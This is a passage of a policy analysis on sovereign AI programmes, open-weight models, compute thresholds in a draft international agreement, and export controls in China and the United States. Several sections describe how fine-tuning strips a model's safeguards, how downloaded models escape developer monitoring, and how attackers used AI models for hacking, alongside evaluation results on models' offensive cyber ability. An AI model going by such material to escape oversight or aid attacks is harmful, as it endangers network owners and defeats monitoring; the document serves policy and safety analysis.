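Switzerland also trained its model, Apertus, from scratch, and it performs below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Although this is one narrow task, it is a common kind for governments, and sending confidential text to a foreign company is hard to justify. A state with similar needs would lose little without access to frontier models, so threatening to cut off that access would provide little leverage.

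India has 11 projects, more than any other country. Its IndiaAI Mission, launched in 2024, organises national training data, supports partnerships with companies to build models, and provides publicly funded computing power. In the first half of 2026, the government added four infrastructure programmes, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. It also presented two Indian models, Sarvam and Param2, at the Delhi summit in February. Officials have played down any ambition to compete with the leading private laboratories, but India is one of the few places, along with South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, where programmes for compute, models and data are all operating.

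Saudi Arabia works with both American and Chinese AI suppliers. Its ALLaM model used Llama as a base, and in September 2026 the kingdom turned to the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic model while it continued to pursue large American partnerships, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). A customer with suppliers in both countries can reject either one's conditions.

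The European Union wants to build "gigafactories" for frontier training, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and expects public and private investors to put in about €20 billion. With chips as fast as H100s, one of these sites would pass the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, so an agreement on frontier training would have to account for it. Europe starts from a weak position because it imports more than 80 percent of its technology stack.

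### Why they pay for it

Tanner and colleagues group governments' motives for building sovereign AI under security, economic gain, culture, and influence over international rules. Security concerns include legal exposure as well as sabotage. Chatham House cites worries about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data. American tariffs and threats over Greenland have made allies less sure they can rely on American technology. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, foreign governments worried more about an American "kill switch" than about the model's dangerous abilities, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

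Some of the cultural aims are quite political. SEA-LION's developers wanted to avoid what they saw as the "West Coast American bias" of existing models. Taiwan built TAIDE partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, which must follow "core socialist" values.

Some governments build AI partly because they expect a domestic industry to give them a say in negotiations over standards, safety tests and access to compute. This motive matters most for an agreement. If governments want a say, an agreement can offer it directly, for less than the cost of a supercomputer. But they would need a real share in decisions, which the Scher draft would initially give only to the United States and China.

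### Are these independent stacks?

Tanner and colleagues argue that full self-sufficiency is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". A few companies or countries dominate each step in the lower layers of the stack, such as minerals, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips. A shortage at any of these steps limits everything above it, so a self-sufficient country needs all of them. The inputs also get cheaper at scale, so dozens of national copies would each be small and expensive. Even the United States, which they rank first in every other layer, does not lead in physical inputs such as minerals and energy.

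They recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list its dependencies at each layer and ask whether a disruption there would stop the rest of the stack from working, whether policy could improve the situation within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether contracts or technical design could reduce the risk. It would then spend on the few layers where it could make a difference, spread its orders over several suppliers, and insist on common standards so that it could switch between them. In most countries the best prospects are in applications, which need local knowledge more than scale.

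Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to Brookings, and they would lose business if countries became self-sufficient. Brookings says the donations did not influence its findings, which the CNAS data support. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and roughly half of all infrastructure and model projects disclose an American partner. CNAS concludes that a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. But the share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, although some of these may have undisclosed partners.

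More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated investment in sovereign computing power, Samira Gazzane writes in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). CNAS counts over a hundred infrastructure projects, but its number is higher probably mostly because it includes announced projects and projects as small as $2 million.

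Some strategies also overlook what the country already has. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares 117 policy documents with countries' positions across 137 elements of the AI supply chain. The documents mostly name finished products such as language models and leave out materials, chip packaging and networking hardware. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four are on Vietnamese territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. A government cannot bargain with a position it has not noticed. Liu and Turobov also caution that neither a local headquarters nor a local factory gives the government control.

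Hardly any government is aiming for a complete domestic AI stack. CSET calls the choice between fully sovereign and fully open systems a false one, since every real stack is a hybrid. Drawing on India and the UAE, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations but that they need not depend on the United States or China. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) treats sovereignty as a capacity to act, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that middle powers could preserve that capacity by working together, although none can match the United States or China on its own. CNAS finds that most governments want to run, change and govern a model at home without needing a foreign company's permission. A downloaded copy of Llama is enough for that, but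 no developer is obliged to publish its next model, and Chatham House warns that relying on other countries' open models may still be a form of dependence.

The two sides agree on most of the facts and differ over whether partial control is worth the money. For an agreement, how fast a cutoff would hurt matters more. South Korea and Abu Dhabi both depend on American technology, but South Korea's H200s belong to SK Telecom and will go on working if Nvidia stops selling, so Washington's influence is over the next purchase. Abu Dhabi's cloud needs Oracle every day, which gives Washington influence now. The index shows the partial retreat that Singh and Sengupta's formula allows for, with weights and data centres moving home first while the chips inside those data centres still come from abroad.

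### Where safety comes in

CNAS does not include safety, in the sense of preventing catastrophic accidents or misuse, among the national interests that qualify a project for its index. This is partly because the index excludes rules that come without investment, but governments also run safety work separately from their sovereign-AI projects. In Britain, one department oversees both the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangers, and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to strengthen national capabilities. Singapore has a safety institute and a testing framework called AI Verify alongside SEA-LION. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets duties for high-impact and generative AI. These governments have people who could check a national model, and an agreement could make such a check a condition of public funding or release.

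Before releasing K2 Think V2, the UAE's institute, MBZUAI, ran a set of safety benchmarks and published the scores. The model behaved safely in about 98 percent of tests on violence, crime and similar content. It refused 89.5 percent of requests to write code that exploits security flaws, a large improvement on the earlier version. It scored 83 percent on privacy and physical safety, where MBZUAI rated the risk "critical". The institute released the weights anyway and said there was room for improvement.

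Those scores describe the model as its Abu Dhabi developer released it. Anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it to refuse fewer requests, so for an agreement on misuse, a more useful test would measure what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. Stanford FSI suggests that governments may come to care more about shared safety once widely available models cause serious harm across borders, for example by disrupting critical infrastructure, though by then many of the models in circulation may be the governments' own.

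## What does a downloaded model put beyond an agreement's reach?

A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of every use. Customers send in text and receive text back, so the company can ask who they are, turn some of them away, watch for misuse, filter dangerous answers, fix a weakness overnight or withdraw the model. Governments can also act through the company, as the US government did when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that most ideas about AI policy depend on governments being able to intervene through a small number of companies with this kind of control.

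Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that anyone can pass on the file and run it on private machines. The International AI Safety Report, cited by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, found no way to roll back every copy or ensure that each one receives safety updates. Further training can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions without them.

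Breaches involving downloaded models are hard to catch because the developer has no usage records. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its model in a large espionage campaign. It could see this because their requests passed through its servers, and it could close their accounts. If they had run a downloaded model on their own chips, no AI company would have had a record of their requests.

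A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a published model can post a corrected version, but the old one still works, and a government that has fine-tuned the old one must repeat that work on the new one. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this, and standard tests often missed the change. A ministry that only wanted better legal translation might therefore run, and publish, a less safe model without knowing it.

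The licence is the only formal control that remains after a developer publishes a model, and it is hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use of Llama, but people allegedly used the model for Chinese military purposes.

Whoever runs a downloaded copy of a model has the host's powers over that copy. A ministry that serves a national model from its own data centre can identify its users, log their queries and install a better version, and it can promise other governments that it will. An agreement could cover that service but not the copies other people made of the same file, and most national programmes publish their weights.

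Governments that fear a foreign cutoff have reason to prefer downloaded models. AISI considers it a benefit of open weights that no provider can alter or retire the model, and negotiators cannot expect these governments to give that up without substantial concessions.

### Eight days on sixteen chips

Limits on training compute do little about adaptation, as a worked example makes clear. Suppose a ministry takes a model with 70 billion weights, the size of Switzerland's Apertus, and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of its own text, equivalent to about 75,000 English books. At six operations per weight per token, the job takes

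6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, sixteen of them finish in a little under eight days. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the ministry pays less than $9,000.

The job uses less than half of the 10²² FLOP at which the Scher draft starts to require notice, and about 1/240 of the 10²⁴ at which it bans new training. It also fits on the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the original training of two open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. Each figure is at least a thousand times the ministry's job and above the 10²⁴ threshold, so the ban would have stopped both models from being built.

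This result assumes that the ministry updates every weight and goes through the text once. Three passes would take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and exceed the notification threshold. Reinforcement learning would add more, because the model has to write out many attempts at each task. Scher and colleagues assume each chip runs at about two and a half times the speed used here, which would cut the job to three days. None of these changes brings the total near 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on case law takes as many operations as training on the same amount of text from hacking manuals, so a compute threshold cannot separate a harmless adaptation from a harmful one.

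For the strongest open models, memory is a bigger obstacle than compute. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for any one token. Training it further on ten billion tokens would take only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. But at two bytes per weight the file fills 5,600 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s hold 1,280. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, which usually reduces quality somewhat, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes just to run, and training needs several times more. The draft's sixteen-chip allowance would therefore restrict the best downloads more than the older ones, though not reliably. The allowance is based on chip speed, not memory, and sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s, hold around 2,250 gigabytes.

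### How far behind the downloads are

The capabilities a state can download depend on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Evaluators usually measure this lag by finding the newest closed model that an open one can match and counting the months between their releases.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error in the scores, they resampled the data many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's central score had to be strictly higher. Epoch had found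 an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open-model developers seem to tune harder to public tests, and closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models, so the index cannot include them.

Private tests support the first suspicion. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which the developer could not have trained on. It used a method from school examinations that puts all the models on one scale of ability, taking into account the difficulty of each question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, it looked level with models only two months old.

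The gap between the models seems to depend on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 44 percent against 78 on CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the American lead, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results.

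The lag between open and closed models has been shorter in hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need a decade of experience, and on "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It estimated the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) tested the same leading open model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, and found it level with a six-month-old closed model in general ability and a four-month-old one in hacking.

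Kimi K3 followed in July. AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. In 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about half the time.

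Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the Kimi weights in early November. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while the skill available to anyone had risen.

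| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
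| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

Independent estimates fall in or near the same range. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general ability and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found a lag of about 4.4 months, with closed models able to handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It used data from METR, an American evaluator that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the October figure for GLM-5.3.

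These estimates all put the lag between three and eight months. The trend is less clear, since AISI found that the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and then held steady, while Epoch's average grew by a month. Some of the disagreement comes from what they measure (hacking alone or overall capability), and some from chance, since one strong release can move the figure by months.

### What the lag means for an agreement

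A delay of this length usefully limits what outsiders hold at any moment, but it gives governments limited time to respond. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, and governments issued warnings. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat those jumps. By November anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, so the capabilities that alarmed governments in the spring were probably public within about seven months.

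An agreement to contain a particular capability would have to be in force before the first downloadable model with that capability is released. Negotiators who start when a closed model first shows the capability have less than a year before that happens, and diplomacy is slow, as the unfinished US-China incident channel shows. Negotiators would have more time if laboratories told governments about dangerous abilities in models they had not released.

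The lag also limits what a supplier can threaten. If an American company stops serving a government that can run the best open models, that government falls back by roughly four to eight months. This would hardly matter for work like Ticino's translations, but it could matter a lot for defending a power grid against attackers with newer tools. Control over access to closed frontier models therefore gives more leverage in security than in ordinary administration.

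Before Kimi K3, American officials and AI companies took comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The gap might grow again. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could stretch Moonshot's delay from six months to a year or longer. The gap would also grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their best work, a choice that governments may be able to influence.

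Developers can make a model less dangerous before they publish it, but it is hard to know how well this works. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The published model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. It might have done better without the cut, or its hacking skill might have come from general programming ability.

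### Harm so far

A high score in a simulation is weaker evidence than an attack on a real network. AISI's older ranges have no defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's single complete run that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Even such a low success rate can be useful to an attacker when attempts are cheap. A long attempt on a range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and AISI estimates that a run of the same length would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

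Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI-assisted hacking had clearly increased since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, and others bought illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency had seen no new kinds of attack, but attackers were faster and more persistent at lower cost. Ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

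This evidence shows only that open models and stolen access to closed models are both already useful to criminals, so removing either would have pushed some attackers towards the other. Older evidence is even harder to divide between open and closed models. The Centre for Future Generations cites a finding by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that more than 80 percent of phishing campaigns aimed at the EU contain AI-generated material, but that figure does not identify the models that produced it.

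The record probably also undercounts misuse of open models. Hosting companies find abuse in their own logs and sometimes publish what they find, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign. When an attacker uses a downloaded model, investigators have to infer from the attack itself whether AI was involved, and which model. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that no widespread catastrophic misuse had occurred, and warned against taking this as proof of safety. More capable models have since become public, but the attacks seen in autumn 2026 were still ones that good practice could stop.

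Defenders gain from open weights too. A hospital or an electricity company can run a downloaded model on its own machines to spot intrusions and repair software, without sending sensitive data to a foreign provider. AISI adds that some safety research needs direct access to the weights. Attackers and defenders download the same file, so which side gains more depends on who uses it better. Defenders have to find every security hole because an attacker needs only one left unrepaired, and small organisations repair slowly.

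AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the most capable closed models can fix their systems before attackers can download something similar. A country whose hospitals and banks cannot use those closed models gets no head start, and open models may be the best defence it has. Its government has good reason to oppose an agreement that restricts open weights unless the agreement offers something in their place.

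### What weights alone do not give

Someone who holds only a model's weights has no claim on the next generation, which the developer might not publish. Training a rival to Kimi K2.5 from scratch would take almost 29 years on the ministry's sixteen chips, so independence from the developer would realistically require many more chips.

Holders of a downloaded model also lack details of how it was trained. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Without that information, a government cannot reproduce the model, check what went into it or correct a fault at its source.

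Anyone with few chips cannot run a downloaded model at large scale. Giving ten million people twenty replies of a thousand tokens each per day from Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP a day, assuming two operations per active weight per token. That is 1,200 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. Chips that serve live users generally run well below 40 percent, so the service would need more of them. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let companies with spare chips take on some of that work. Under the Scher draft, inspectors would know about a service this large, even though they could not recall the model.

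Finally, downloaded weights do not come with the skill to use them well. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the advantage of the leading companies increasingly comes from the software that serves the model, the safety tools, and engineers who can improve all of it quickly. Europe has fewer than two qualified candidates for every three vacancies in advanced AI engineering. The Centre also notes that in fields such as biology, the specialised data needed to adapt a model for dangerous work is often harder to get than the model. An agreement that protected that data would still constrain people who already have the weights.

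## Can states still control which new models are released for download?

Nobody can recall a published model, so an agreement has to apply before release, when only a few developers matter much. Thousands of people modify and redistribute open-weight models, but 32 of the 36 base models that national projects have named came from Meta, Mistral, Google or Alibaba. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that by March developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba did not publish its next model, those developers would have to keep using the old one or find another supplier.

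However, more companies are starting to publish models. In July 2026 Meituan, best known in China for food delivery, published LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights trained on 50,000 Chinese-made processors, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). A deal among the famous laboratories would not have covered Meituan, but a deal between governments might have, because Meituan is subject to the same authorities as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

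### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. The ministries took comments until 15 November and had apparently not published a final version by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

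The prohibited AI entries include technology for generating and mutating malicious code, models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and high-performing agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The restricted entries include AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities and some of the software that lets agents plan long tasks or work in large teams. According to 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a large model is restricted if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

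The compute test alone could miss strong Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the threshold amount. The other tests catch more models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is in the top ten according to 荣. But the ranking test is better suited to protecting a commercial lead than to safety, because a model drops out of the top ten when better ones appear, even though it is still just as able to break into a hospital's network.

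How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how the model reaches foreigners. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported the commerce ministry's explanation, which comes to this:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through a programming interface, website or app | Not an export |
| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | Not an export |
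| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Export, needs a licence |
| By download, if the developer publishes the weights | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| By download, if the weights are already public | Exempt |

The full licence requirement therefore applies to private installations. A government that buys an unpublished Chinese model to run on its own servers, as Zhipu AI's packages for foreign governments allow, would need Beijing's approval if the model met any of the tests, but it could download a published model without anyone's approval.

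The draft would hardly slow publication today, because the ministry describes an automatic licence as approval more or less on filing. But developers would have to tell the state before they publish, and the state could later make approval harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke concluded in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the flow of models but was making clear that it could. CNAS, in an October analysis of what the draft means for sovereign AI, called it a signal of a potential shift in Beijing's stance. One early case suggests that little has changed so far: Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, in early November, when the registration rule was already in force, so officials did not stop the model even if they examined it first.

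The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing launched in July, when the exports serve joint training, technology sharing or rule-making. Publishing a model earns China goodwill, but Beijing cannot choose who benefits. Licences let it offer models to selected countries, an inducement it did not have while its companies published everything. Pakistan, a founding member, could get a strong unpublished model on better terms than a country outside the organisation. The effect on an international safety agreement depends on whether Beijing attaches safety conditions to the licences, and the draft is mostly about who may have the technology.

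### Why Beijing has allowed publication

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. Officials also saw advantages in publication. Published models showed that China was closer to the frontier than outsiders had thought, and they help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also let foreigners run Chinese models on their own chips when the developers have too few to serve everyone. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes the policy as a hedge against American limits on computing power. If so, each new limit on chips gives Beijing another reason to keep allowing publication, which would make an agreement on releases harder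 to reach.

Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, because anyone who tries to reach a large audience online in China has to pass several layers of identity checks. He thinks it entirely possible that the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests will change their minds about allowing downloads, but it evidently had not by August, when British and American testers rated Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a model that Anthropic released in June, so that gap is now a weaker reason for calm.

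Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

A Chinese developer could try to escape these rules by moving abroad, but the case of Manus suggests this is difficult. Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and by August Manus was independent again. 荣 says the case pushed the government towards the new catalogue.

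### What Washington can control

The United States once controlled exports of model weights under classification 4E091, which the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created in January 2025. The control covered advanced closed models, including those that foreigners trained on American-controlled hardware, but not models whose weights were public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that this exemption gave countries in the rule's middle tier a reason to publish their models' weights, since publication freed a model from American control. The rule, meant to contain advanced models, could therefore have increased the number available for download.

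The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a regulation that mostly tightened chip controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The US government can still intervene in individual cases. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Such an order works because the developer runs the model. Beijing's draft would instead control the transfer of the model itself and leave hosted access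 alone. A foreign government choosing between these two risks might well prefer the Chinese one, because a change of policy in Beijing would not switch off a model it had already installed.

American law may also make publication harder to control. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. If an agreement required China and the United States to review models before release, Beijing could comply by instructing a few companies, while Washington might need a new law and would probably have to defend it in court. Chinese negotiators would then have some reason to question whether the American commitment would last.

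Washington has meanwhile debated what to do about Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that it had neither banned them outright nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. It was relying on government purchasing bans and support for American alternatives. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), published six days later, suggests that the United States had by then imposed or at least threatened something stronger. Purchasing bans change which models American agencies use, but they don't stop a ministry in Uganda from building on Qwen.

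### What the companies have committed to

On 24 July 2026, well over a hundred companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that asks American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories include Meta, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and France's Mistral, but not Anthropic.

The letter defends the freedom to publish but doesn't commit anyone to publishing. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* notes that OpenAI and Google keep their frontier systems closed. Both have, however, published smaller models that national projects use. Amazon has published the weights of its Ergo model. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba has published a version of Qwen3.8-Max, while Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. A national programme that plans to rebuild its model on each new release depends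 on business decisions that may change from year to year.

Companies also differ in how carefully they check their models before publishing them. Özcan and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. Mistral had reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which advises developers to adopt safety measures before release. Because there is no common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

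### The case for restriction and the case against

Özcan and colleagues would have independent evaluators set risk thresholds and assess models against them. A developer would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks could be mitigated, and could share models that fell short under tighter conditions. This would not restrict most national models, since they are weaker than what anyone can already download. But the evidence would be hard to get. Moonshot's removal of hacking data did not stop Kimi K3.1 Pro from matching Mythos 5. An evaluator would have to judge what skilled people could get the model to do after release, however much effort they put in.

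The industry letter's signatories argue that restricting open models would make the world less safe. They accept that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that closed models can also leak or fail without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest, since they sell the chips and cloud services used to run open models. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and defenders do benefit from open models.

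Instead of a ban, the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for a product that the maker can withdraw, but the harm from published weights may become apparent only after thousands of people have the file. A rule that requires proof of harm could block later releases but could not undo the one that caused the harm.

Another objection is that if only one country held back, its rivals would gain. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow China and would send the world's developers to Chinese models. Chinese models account for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, up from the 17 percent that Brookings reported for the year to August 2025, if the two counts are comparable. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees China giving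 away weights to sell the services around them. This is a good argument against acting alone but a much weaker one against a joint rule, which Beijing would already have the licensing system to apply under China's new catalogue.

### If the leading publishers agreed and others did not

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody under their jurisdiction would publish a model above a certain level of hacking capability without a shared assessment. The rule would cover Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Meituan and Amazon. It would not cover other countries' national projects that train models from scratch, and most governments in the CNAS index publish the weights of their models.

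A rough calculation shows how long the agreement might hold. South Korea's A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Kimi K2.5, one of the leading Chinese open models of its generation, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 2.9 times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an estimate cited in the Scher draft, a team with as much compute as A.X K1 used could match Kimi K2.5 about a year after Moonshot trained it. The same team would need about two years to match a model trained with ten times that compute. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by three to eight months. An agreement among the leaders alone could therefore give defenders noticeably more time without containing a capability permanently.

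The true delay could be longer or shorter. The calculation assumes that better training methods reach outsiders. They now do so partly through open releases and the accompanying papers, so an agreement that reduced both would slow outsiders down. More chips would speed them up, and if the European Union builds its planned gigafactories, compute will no longer hold European developers back.

Outsiders could also learn from models they cannot download. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Zhou writes that Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts on Claude in October 2026 and responded with measures that included preventing users from editing the conversation history. The industry letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique, but not unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. If an agreement covered downloads but not distillation,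 any developer with an account could still get around it.

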